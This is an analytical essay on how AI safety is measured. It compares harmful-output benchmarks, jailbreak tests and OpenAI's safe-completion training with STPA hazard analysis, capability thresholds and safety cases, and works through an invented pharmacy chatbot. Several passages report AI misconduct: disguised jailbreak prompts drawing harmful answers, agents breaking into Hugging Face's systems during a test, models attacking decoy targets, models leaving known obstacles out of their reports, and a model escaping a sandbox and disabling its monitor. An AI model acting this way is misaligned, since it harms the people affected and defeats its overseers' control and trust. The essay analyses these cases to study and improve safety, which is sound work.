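Ghosh and colleagues grade the results on a five-step scale from "Poor" to "Excellent". Most of the grades depend on how a system's share of violating responses compares with that of a reference built from existing models. If the reference gives violating responses to 2% of the prompts, a chatbot with the same share would get the middle grade, "Good", and one with a much higher share would get a lower grade.

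A relative grade helps a company choose between two chatbots because it compares how often each one breaks the rules with the usual rate, but it doesn't show how many violations are tolerable. If the reference models had been worse, the same chatbot could have earned a better grade with the same responses. An airline regulator would not accept a brake just because it failed about as often as other brakes on the market, but chatbot regulators have no agreed limit on violations to apply instead.

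The public AILuminate samples also can't be used to measure how often a guard model blocks harmless prompts. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues noticed that these samples and the other four benchmarks in their evaluation contained only unsafe prompts. They added 600 harmless prompts, many of which resembled violations, and found that Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4.8% of them. Tests of chatbots can have the same gap. A clinic's chatbot that refused every question about medicine would be useless to patients but would still do well on a test made only of unsafe prompts.

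### Plain prompts and disguised ones

A harmful-output rate also depends heavily on how testers phrase their requests. To study this, Li and colleagues built DiagSafe, a benchmark of 3,489 prompts in Chinese and English, divided into two sets. DiagBase has 2,401 prompts, including direct harmful requests and well-known types of jailbreak (prompts that try to get around a model's training to refuse). The 1,088 prompts in DiagAttack each hide a harmful request inside an ordinary-looking task, such as creative writing with a set character, format and tone.

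Every model did worse on the disguised requests. Across the eleven models in the main experiment, the rate on DiagAttack was between 1.9 and 8.4 times the rate on DiagBase. Li and colleagues later tested several newer models in the same way, with these results for three of them:

| Model | Harmful-output rate on DiagBase | Harmful-output rate on DiagAttack | Rate on both sets together |
|---|---|---|---|
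| GLM-5.3 | 9.5% | 20.9% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.8% | 47.5% | 18.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 14.9% | 53.5% | 26.8% |

DeepSeek's model looks safer than GLM-5.3 on the first set and much less safe on the second. GLM-5.3 is ahead in the combined figure, partly because of the number of prompts in each set. DeepSeek's model would have come out ahead if a much smaller share of the requests had been disguised. Neither ranking is wrong, since a school whose pupils ask blunt questions and a company that expects skilled attackers could reasonably choose different models.

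Li and colleagues suggest that the difference between the sets arises because following instructions and refusing harmful requests compete in training. A detailed task with a role and a format strongly prompts the model to follow instructions, so it refuses less readily. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly.

A single rate can also hide how bad the responses were. One DiagAttack prompt told the models to play a kind, funny man who answers every question about inhaling gas from cream canisters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro described the pleasant sensations without enough warning about the risks. MiniMax-M3 did the same and explained how to make the canisters and where to get them. Each response adds one to the count of harmful outputs, although MiniMax-M3's would do much more to help a user inhale the gas.

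Models with similar overall rates of harmful responses can also differ within categories. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and Kimi-K2.6 had overall rates between 18.6% and 20.9%. On prompts about suicide and self-harm, DeepSeek's model had a rate of 20.1%, compared with 13.0% for Kimi-K2.6. On radiological and nuclear topics, the three models' rates ranged from 11.6% to 26.0%. A buyer who looked only at the overall rates might treat the three models as equally safe.

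These figures come from artificial conversations. One language model wrote the prompts, and another wrote the rubrics and graded the responses. The tested models ran without filters. The rates are good evidence that disguised requests draw harmful responses from current models more often than direct ones, but they do not estimate how often people receive harmful responses from products built on those models.

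### Training a model on the safety of its outputs

The idea that safety lies in the output has also changed how laboratories train their models. OpenAI used to train its models mainly to recognise and refuse harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's own account of the method that replaced this in GPT-5.

Their main objection to the old method is that a request often does not reveal what the user wants. They give the example of two questions about how to ignite the material in fireworks from a distance. Both called for the same technical information, but one read like an engineering exercise and the other like a request for help with an explosive. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered the first in full and refused the second, so a malicious user could get the information by wording the request like an engineering exercise.

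Questions like this are "dual-use" because both honest and malicious people have reasons to ask them. A model that can only comply or refuse must either help malicious users or turn away honest ones. Yuan and colleagues therefore train the model to choose among three responses, based on what it can safely write. It can answer in full, give general information without dangerous detail, or refuse and suggest something else that would help. GPT-5 declined to give the figures for the fireworks question but referred the user to professional standards and offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier.

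OpenAI had to rewrite its policy on crime to make this possible. The policy used to depend on whether a user was asking for advice or instructions on wrongdoing, and it now depends on whether the response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". For example, a model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not a practical guide. The user's intent still matters in one case. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give other people.

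In the first of two training stages, OpenAI gives a model the written policy along with a prompt, and the model reasons about the policy before it answers. A second model removes the examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains its new model on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers, but leaves the policy text out of the prompts so that the new model learns to apply the rules without being given them.

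The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses, receives a score for each, and gradually becomes more likely to produce the kind that score well. Two graders read the prompt and the final response. One gives a safety score, *s*, from 0 for a severe violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance. The other gives a helpfulness score, *h*, also from 0 to 1. The reward, *r*, is their product:

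r = h × s

Suppose a user asks how thieves steal cars. A detailed guide might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general overview with advice on protecting a car might score 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.7. Training would therefore favour the overview.

Because OpenAI multiplies the scores, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score of 0. If it added them instead, the guide would earn 1 and the refusal 1.1, so training would favor the refusal only slightly. A refusal can also earn a good reward if it includes an explanation and alternatives, because the helpfulness grader gives credit for supporting the user's underlying goal.

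Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5's reasoning version gave safe responses more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Its safe responses were also more helpful. But GPT-5 was a newer and more capable model, so the new training may not explain all of the difference.

A controlled experiment addressed this problem by comparing two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. The model with the new training was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others, although it did slightly worse on malicious requests about crime. It improved most clearly in helpfulness. Its safe responses to malicious prompts scored over a point higher on a four-point scale, because it offered warnings and alternatives where the other model simply refused.

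These graders applied OpenAI's policies, which OpenAI had also used to train the models, so the gains could have meant only that the models had learned to satisfy one company's rules. To check this, the researchers asked outside reviewers to judge responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without showing them the policy. The reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5's responses as safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and chose GPT-5's response as more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%. The gains are more convincing because reviewers who had not seen the policy also favoured GPT-5.

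Yuan and colleagues also looked at the severity of the remaining mistakes, which a harmful-output rate leaves out. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. The graders combined the severity of the possible harm with its likelihood, much as engineers usually define risk. However, they estimated the likelihood from the text alone, without any record of what readers had done with similar responses.

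### Conversations and actions

A single prompt and response was a convenient unit when chatbots mostly answered one question at a time. Laboratories have since extended the unit to whole conversations. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which only the conversation as a whole reveals that the user may be planning harm. It also tests the model together with a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's October update on two related models, includes mental health tests in which a simulated user pressures the model.

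Testers need a rule for turning a conversation into one result. In some of their tests, Li and colleagues grade every turn and count the whole conversation as unsafe if any turn is unsafe. They found that models became more likely to give a harmful response as a conversation went on.

OpenAI applies a similarly strict rule to repeated attacks. It uses automated attackers that read Astra's replies and change their approach, and counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of withstanding *n* attempts would be:

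(1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a model would withstand a single attempt 99% of the time but all of 100 attempts only about 37% of the time. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows how a low average failure rate can hide a weak defence. The rule also resembles STPA's worst-case assumption, although OpenAI can test only against the worst attackers it has been able to build.

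An agent's output may be an action, so OpenAI's agentic tests judge what Astra does with its tools as well as its final message. Otherwise, a model could send a harmful email and then pass the test by writing a refusal. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data, take more access than it needs, or get around controls. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Astra also received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

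Some newer tests cover what an agent tells people about its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a section named "Blocker Deception". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models were more likely than Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Anthropic has also tested for harmful actions outside a conversation. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi lists a section title from Anthropic's November card that refers to a model's tendency to publish harmful content to public package registries, the online libraries from which programmers download shared code.

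Testing actions brings the laboratories' unit closer to STPA's unsafe control action. A grader can often recognise a hateful sentence without knowing where it appeared, but can't judge whether a bank transfer is harmful without knowing who authorised it. Testers therefore have to supply a context that includes a user, a set of permissions and some data that the agent could damage. They invent or simulate much of this context, so the result depends on how well it matches the conditions in which people will use the agent.

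### The case for testing outputs

Laboratories have good reasons for working this way, since they control their models but not most of what surrounds those models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not set the rota at a clinic or decide who reads its inbox, and they may not know the clinic exists. STPA draws the system boundary around what the designers can control, so a laboratory's system is the model, its filters and the rules on who may use it. A content policy is a set of constraints the laboratory can enforce within that boundary.

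This reason is especially strong for open-weight models, the only kind Li and colleagues tested. Anyone can download such a model and run it without any filters, so the developer depends on whatever restraint it trained into the model, and a determined user may remove even that by training the model further.

A laboratory that runs its own service can better account for how its models are used. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic adjusts its safeguards to broad groups of users, but it cannot analyse each user's workplace.

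Output tests are also easy to repeat. A laboratory can run the same prompts on every new version of a model before release to check whether a change has made it worse. OpenAI retried earlier successful jailbreaks on Astra for this reason. With GPT-6.2, according to a passage quoted by thezvi, OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks had declined and adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. An STPA analysis can also guide design changes, but it doesn't give a laboratory a number to compare from week to week.

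Testers can also use the numbers to compare models, provided that they keep everything else the same. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a large difference probably reflects a real improvement, but the tests may exaggerate its size. In the fixed jailbreak tests in Astra's system card, OpenAI used prompts that attacker models had written to defeat its earlier models, so it expected those models to score badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise them.

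Comparisons between separate system cards are much weaker. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test prompts change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores across cards. Scores from two laboratories with different policies would be even less comparable. A shared test such as AILuminate avoids this problem by applying one set of rules to every product.

An improvement to a model also reaches every product that uses it. One example is better resistance to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document in the hope that an agent will obey them. OpenAI reports that its model withstood 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23%, so the share that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. A small company that builds a booking agent on Astra gets this protection without hiring a safety engineer or knowing what prompt injection is. If each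 company had to find and fix the problem itself, many would not.

Some outputs are also harmful, or nearly so, regardless of the setting. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues specify that their classifiers must always flag it at maximum severity, although a system's operator can adjust the classifier's sensitivity for most other subjects. A laboratory does not need to know where its model will be used to decide that it should never produce such material, and a test that counts how often the model does so measures something worth preventing everywhere.

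## Capability thresholds and safety cases in the laboratories

Counting harmful outputs is of little use for preventing a disaster that has never happened and would be unacceptable even once. For risks of that size, laboratories start from an outcome to prevent, as safety engineers do. They work out which abilities a model would need to help cause it, test for those abilities, and strengthen their safeguards if a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared three companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three had set conditions for halting development or deployment if their safeguards were too weak.

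### From a severe harm to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on catastrophic risks. Its second version, from April 2025, defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. In May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and in September it applied the framework's thresholds to GPT-6 Astra.

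OpenAI's framework covers three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each field, OpenAI writes a threat model, an account of how an AI model could contribute to severe harm. It then sets two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and "Critical" if it opens a new kind of route. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development.

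For biological weapons, the reasoning behind the High threshold runs as follows:

1. The severe harm is an attack that kills thousands of people with a known biological agent.
2. In the threat model, people with only basic technical training want to make such a weapon but lack the expertise, and an AI model supplies it.
3. A model crosses the threshold if it gives these novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021.
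4. OpenAI must then protect the model with stronger security controls and, before releasing it, add safeguards against misuse.

OpenAI tracks a field in this way only if it meets five criteria. The field must have a plausible causal path to severe harm, and the relevant ability must be measurable. The harm must be large enough, must not have been possible in the same way with older tools, and must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI removed political persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not meet the criteria, and handles it through other policies.

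STPA has no equivalent to the requirement to measure the ability, and stakeholders can name a loss that nobody knows how to test for. OpenAI does study some dangers that it cannot yet measure well, such as a model undermining its own safeguards, but it does not set High and Critical thresholds for them.

### Testing what a model can do

A refusal counts as a success in a harmful-output test, but in a capability test it hides what the model can do. A model can therefore have a perfect safe completion rate and still cross a capability threshold. To estimate what a determined attacker could get out of a model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, with the highest settings and the best available tools. It treats the result as a lower bound because people may later find ways to draw out more.

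Every model the framework covers first goes through automated tests. OpenAI has chosen scores on these tests that suggest a threshold may be near. If the results are unclear, it can order slower studies, such as laboratory experiments or trials by outside experts. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, weighs all this evidence rather than relying on any single score, and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership.

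### Where the hazard is missing

Severe harm in OpenAI's framework is like a loss in STPA, except that OpenAI sets a minimum size for it. Before releasing a model that has crossed a threshold, OpenAI writes a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could occur and the safeguards against each. The listed ways resemble STPA's loss scenarios, and the safeguards support claims that resemble its safety constraints, such as the claim that malicious users cannot get past the model's refusals.

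The capability threshold takes the place of the hazard in this chain, but it describes what one component can do, not the state of the whole system. A model that can break into well-protected computers is no danger on a machine that nobody can reach. Like "aircraft in flight", this capability also fails one of the criteria for a hazard, because the system's designers do not want to prevent it. Defenders use the same skill to find and repair flaws, and OpenAI notes that reducing risk usually does not require reducing capability.

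An STPA analyst might instead write "an unauthorised person has access to a model that can break into hardened systems", or "an agent with this ability is acting outside its permitted scope". Each description combines the ability with a condition a laboratory can control.

A threshold still has an advantage over these entries, because a laboratory can test for an ability before it knows who will use the model or for what. The test gives the laboratory an early signal that it needs a fuller analysis. But the signal only concerns powerful models. The clinic's chatbot could be far below every threshold and still put a patient's message in an unread inbox.

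### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, on 7 August 2026, that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had them, which made Astra the first model it had placed at that level.

A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw, all without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

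OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws, and Astra turned all of them into exploits. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently published serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it also wrote an attack that ran commands on a computer when a browser opened a file, and it combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

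These results cover a few important targets, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI judged the evidence as a whole and chose the more cautious reading.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI should halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. OpenAI was keeping its largest planned run on hold, but some work on Astra continued under stricter controls. It restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it formally designated Astra as Critical. In its September announcement, OpenAI wrote that safeguards for a Critical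 model must cover malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, but it did not include a new edition of the framework.

OpenAI does not use STPA's terms, but its safeguards for Astra fit the form of safety constraints:

| Safety constraint | How OpenAI enforced it |
|---|---|
| People must not use Astra to attack hardened systems | Training to refuse, classifiers, stricter limits on high-risk accounts, and advanced features for only a small group of testers at first |
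| Astra must stay within its authorised scope | Training to respect security restrictions |
| If Astra leaves that scope, something must detect and stop it | Monitors that check its reasoning and actions and can halt a task |
| Code that Astra writes in training must not reach the internet | Isolated computers and networks, arranged so that one breach is not enough |

The need for the last two constraints became clear in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Astra was not involved. OpenAI later took the hardest tasks from that test and surrounded them with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI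 built this test from an incident it already understood, and the next incident may take another form.

OpenAI also changed the system around the model by expanding its monitoring, which before the incident did not cover every run in which a model used tools. In STAMP's terms, the people in charge had lacked feedback about part of the process they were supposed to control. OpenAI now monitors all training and evaluation with tools for models at Sol's level or above, and all use of Astra with tools. It estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

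When the monitoring system detects suspicious activity in this research, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If a serious breach looks likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the suspicious activity is first detected. In STPA, a pause that comes too late is an unsafe control action, and an analyst would ask how far an attack could spread in that hour, which OpenAI's post does not estimate.

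### Safety cases

In many dangerous industries, companies don't just list their safeguards but also explain in a safety case why those safeguards are enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case sets out a claim, the evidence for it, and the reasoning that connects them, so that a reviewer can look for weak points.

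Anthropic included a similar idea in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart to OpenAI's framework. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a commitment to write an "affirmative case" about models that pursue misaligned goals. The case had to identify the most immediate risks and explain how Anthropic had reduced them "to acceptable levels". Anthropic issued a third version of the policy in February 2026.

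OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It said this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, which it called "an aspirational north star". OpenAI doubted that such cases could be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity.

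Laboratories traditionally did most of their safety testing shortly before release, but the Hugging Face incident happened during testing, when no customer was using the agents. A model can therefore cause harm while its developer is still finding out what it can do.

OpenAI's guidelines deal with how to train a model to behave, how to contain it, and how to monitor it. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports, they include these measures:

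- checking training data by hand and with AI agents, and penalising models that exploit flaws in their tests
- tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, with limits that block further training
- using versions of the model from partway through training to attack the sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs
- storing records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter later
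- setting up alerts that page a person on call and automatically pause a run before it does harm.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of models by OpenAI's staff or the public. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the processes OpenAI had introduced by 18 November. OpenAI had also decided to train frontier models without live internet access. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are enough for the model's abilities and access.

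A safety case for a training run therefore has to show that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk in its particular sandbox, with its particular permissions, monitors and people on call. Showing that the model behaves well is not enough, because the case also depends on these safeguards. The sandbox must contain a model of this ability, and the monitors must detect any breach. The alert must reach someone with the authority to stop the run, and the run must actually stop when that person orders it.

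Such a case also has to address how the protections depend on one another. If a sandbox and a monitor each failed 1% of the time, and the failures were independent, both would fail together only 0.01% of the time:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

But a model skilled enough to escape the sandbox may also be able to disable the monitor or erase the monitor's records. The chance that both fail could then be close to 1%, a hundred times higher. A safety case that presented separate test results for the sandbox and the monitor would not account for this. The risk of both failing together is one reason to store the records where the model cannot change them.

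Outside assessors have begun to examine some of these claims. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert safeguards, whether strong tests can make them try, whether they have tried during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal an attempt. The first three questions concern the models' training and behaviour, and only the last involves the monitors. None of the questions covers whether staff would respond in time. OpenAI describes the assessments as complementing its safety cases, so it may address the response there.

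The proposal in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies to companies that develop frontier systems, not to those that build products on them. Even if a laboratory wrote an excellent safety case, the proposal would not require anyone to write one for the clinic's chatbot, inbox and weekend rota.

### How much risk is acceptable

A safety case has to show that a system's risk is within a set limit. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that in other industries, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, and engineers then make the safety case. According to the paper, AI laboratories have instead set their own vague limits and used the term "safety case" for arguments that do not meet the traditional standard.

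They give nuclear power as an example. The engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, which he considered comparable to the ordinary risks of living. Engineers also set limits for individual protective functions. A Safety Integrity Level specifies how often such a function may fail when something calls on it:

risk reduction = 1 ÷ probability of failure on demand

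At the lowest level, a function may fail between 1% and 10% of the time, so it reduces the risk by a factor of 10 to 100. At the highest level, it may fail at most 0.01% of the time, so it reduces the risk by a factor of at least 10,000.

Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests. Taken as a probability of failure on demand, that would reduce the risk by a factor of about 12, near the bottom of the lowest level. This comparison is rough and in some ways unfair to OpenAI, which chose difficult prompts and does not rely on refusals alone. It is also too generous in one way, because attackers can search for prompts that work and reuse them, whereas emergencies on a machine are not aimed at the protective system's weak points.

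OpenAI's framework has no figure of this kind. It defines how large an outcome counts as severe harm, but its safeguards only have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, with no stated probability. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also complains that the sections on safeguards do not specify a level of assurance. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly capable model without comparable protection. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than its competitor. Outsiders cannot check whether a laboratory has kept to an unstated limit, even if that limit is strict in practice.

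Khlaaf and Myers West also object to treating capability tests as hazard analysis. They argue that safety depends on context, which is also a premise of STPA, so engineers cannot assess the safety of a general-purpose model in the abstract.

The main reply to the demand for numbers is that new capabilities have no record of failures from which to calculate a probability. OpenAI comes close to this argument in its framework, writing that safeguards may have to reduce the risk of harms that have never occurred. A valve manufacturer can test thousands of valves or count failures in service, but there are no past cases of an AI model causing a cyberattack with thousands of deaths, and a new model may fail in ways that its predecessors did not.

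This reply explains why a laboratory cannot prove that it meets a numerical limit, but not why there should be no limit. A government could set an acceptable probability of a thousand deaths before anyone knew how to measure that probability, and could refuse permission when the evidence was too weak. Some relevant statistics are also becoming available, such as how often agents attack decoys, how quickly monitors raise an alert, and how often a sandbox fails under attack.

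Safety engineers disagree about the value of such numbers. Leveson and Thomas, who reject failure probabilities for software, would trust a Safety Integrity Level for Astra little more than a promise to minimise its risk sufficiently. They would want to know which unsafe states OpenAI had identified and what kept the system out of each one. A laboratory can answer both questions without a record of past disasters.

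## One pharmacy assistant analysed both ways

This section applies an output test and an STPA analysis to the same invented product, a pharmacy chain's chat assistant that runs on a general-purpose language model. Patients ask how much of a medicine to take and when, and the assistant answers from the chain's record of their prescriptions. It can also pass a case to a pharmacist, who replies in the same chat. Patients start 200,000 conversations with it every day. The chain and all the figures are also invented.

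### Six harmful answers in 2,000

The chain's testers write 2,000 dose questions, attach a made-up patient record to each, and send them to the assistant. To test the model alone, they switch off a separate program that blocks doses above a medicine's safe maximum. A grader compares each answer with the record. Under the chain's policy, an answer is harmful if its dose differs from the record or exceeds the safe maximum, or if it leaves out an essential warning. The grader marks six answers as harmful, a harmful-output rate of 0.3%.

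Another 2,000 questions of the same kind would probably produce a slightly different count. The Wilson interval is a way of expressing this uncertainty that works well for small counts:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the measured rate (0.003), *n* is the number of prompts (2,000), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 0.14% to 0.65%. If the testers repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate.

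At a rate of 0.3%, 200,000 conversations a day would produce about 600 harmful answers, with the interval running from about 275 to 1,300. The test is also too small to detect modest improvements. If a new version of the model gave three harmful answers instead of six, its interval would run from 0.05% to 0.44%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The interval also assumes that the grader is right, and medical harm is hard to grade. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which presents an automated harm test for medical answers, cites a study in which different language models' absolute scores had an agreement of only 0.042, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical safety benchmark, calls physicians' severe-harm ratings "inherently noisy" and required three physicians to agree on each one. The pharmacy's grader has an easier task when it compares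 a number with a record, but it still has to decide which warnings are essential. If a stricter grader marked six more answers as harmful, the estimate would double to 1,200 a day.

### Test prompts and real patients

The estimate of 600 a day only holds if the test prompts resemble real use, including the mix of questions. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 prompts concern children, and that these produced four of the six harmful answers. The rate is then 2% for children and about 0.11% for adults. If 30% of real conversations concern children, the overall rate is:

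0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 0.11% ≈ 0.68%

That is about 1,360 harmful answers a day, above the Wilson interval's upper limit. The interval accounts for chance in which prompts were selected, but not for a test with too few questions about children.

Real conversations also tend to be longer than test prompts. One test for medical models, PatientSafetyBench, consists of 466 short patient queries with one response each, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). If a pharmacy patient receives four answers in a conversation, and each has an independent 0.3% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

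1 − 0.997⁴ ≈ 1.2%

About 2,400 conversations a day would then contain a harmful answer, although the model would be no worse than before.

The same answer can also be safe for one patient and dangerous for another. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) studied this with real conversations. The researchers paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their chat histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. A language model scored the safety of ChatGPT's responses from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted a conversation as high-risk if any response scored 3 or less. About one in five was high-risk.

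The users in 5,657 conversations had revealed something relevant about themselves in earlier chats, such as a chronic illness or a past operation. When the researchers had the model score these conversations again with that information, about a quarter of those it had first rated low-risk became high-risk. Ratings changed the most for conversations about fitness, since advice to fast or lift heavy weights suits most healthy adults but can injure someone with an ulcer or a recent surgical wound.

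These results cannot be converted into a rate for the pharmacy assistant, because the participants were crowdworkers, ChatGPT answers a much wider range of questions, and the researchers had scores from a language model but no data on health outcomes. But the results suggest that a test with one question and no history can pass many answers that are wrong for the person asking. The pharmacy's testers reduce this problem by attaching a patient record to each question. But they write the records themselves, so a record is out of date only if a tester deliberately makes it so.

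### Losses, hazards and constraints

An STPA analyst starts by asking patients, pharmacists, the chain's managers and the regulator what they cannot accept. They agree on three losses:

- L-1: injury or death of a patient
- L-2: exposure of health data
- L-3: loss of access to medicine.

The analyst then draws the system boundary around everything the chain can control, which includes the assistant, the record system, the pharmacists' working hours and the schedule on which the chain collects changes from doctors' clinics. The patients' illnesses and the doctors' decisions are outside it. Within this boundary, "the service" can be in four hazardous states:

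| Hazard | Losses | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: The service has given a patient a dose that is wrong for them at that time | L-1 | The service must give each patient only a dose that is right for them at that time |
| H-2: The service leaves a patient who needs a pharmacist waiting longer than is safe | L-1, L-3 | The service must connect such a patient with a pharmacist within a safe time |
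| H-3: The service makes a patient's health data available to someone with no right to it | L-2 | The service must make health data available only to people with a right to it |
| H-4: The service leaves a patient unable to take a prescribed medicine when a dose is due | L-1, L-3 | The service must enable patients to take their prescribed medicines on time |

The analyst also adds the constraint that if H-1 occurs despite the precautions, the service must detect the wrong dose and warn the patient in time to limit the harm.

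These entries resemble those in *A prospective hazard analysis of real-time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, an STPA study of a radiotherapy technique. The hazards in that study include treating the wrong patient, giving the wrong radiation dose and delaying treatment. The language model does not appear in any of the pharmacy's entries. H-1 covers a wrong dose whether it comes from the assistant, a pharmacist or a mistake in the record, because the patient is in the same danger in each case.

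The chain's content policy overlaps with H-1 but has no entry for H-2 or H-4. An assistant that passed every question to a pharmacist would have a harmful-output rate of zero, but patients with urgent problems could wait hours in the resulting queue.

### Who controls the dose

The regulator is at the top of the control structure. It licenses the chain, sets rules for it, and receives incident reports and inspection results. The chain's managers write the assistant's instructions, decide how many pharmacists are on duty, and schedule record updates. They receive complaints, figures on the length of the pharmacists' queue, and the weekly harmful-output rate.

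The pharmacists can advise patients, correct records and call doctors, but they see a conversation only if the assistant passes it to them. The assistant answers questions about doses and passes cases to the pharmacists, based on the patient's messages and the record. Patients are controllers too, because they decide what to swallow and don't have to follow the assistant's advice. The record system carries information from the clinics to the assistant and the pharmacists, but doesn't control anyone.

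The diagram already shows a type of flaw that Leveson and Thomas describe, in which feedback goes to someone who cannot act on it. The engineers who maintain the record system can see how late its updates arrive, but they are not responsible for dosing advice. The assistant gives that advice, but it receives a dose without the date of the last update. The managers could change the schedule, but they get no reports on how often patients ask about a dose that has changed since the last update.

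### Two control actions

The analyst next looks for ways in which the assistant's two actions could lead to the hazards:

| How the action is unsafe | Give a dose answer | Pass to a pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant does not take it | It gives no answer when a dose is due and no pharmacist is on duty (H-4) | It does not pass on the case when a patient describes signs of an overdose (H-2) |
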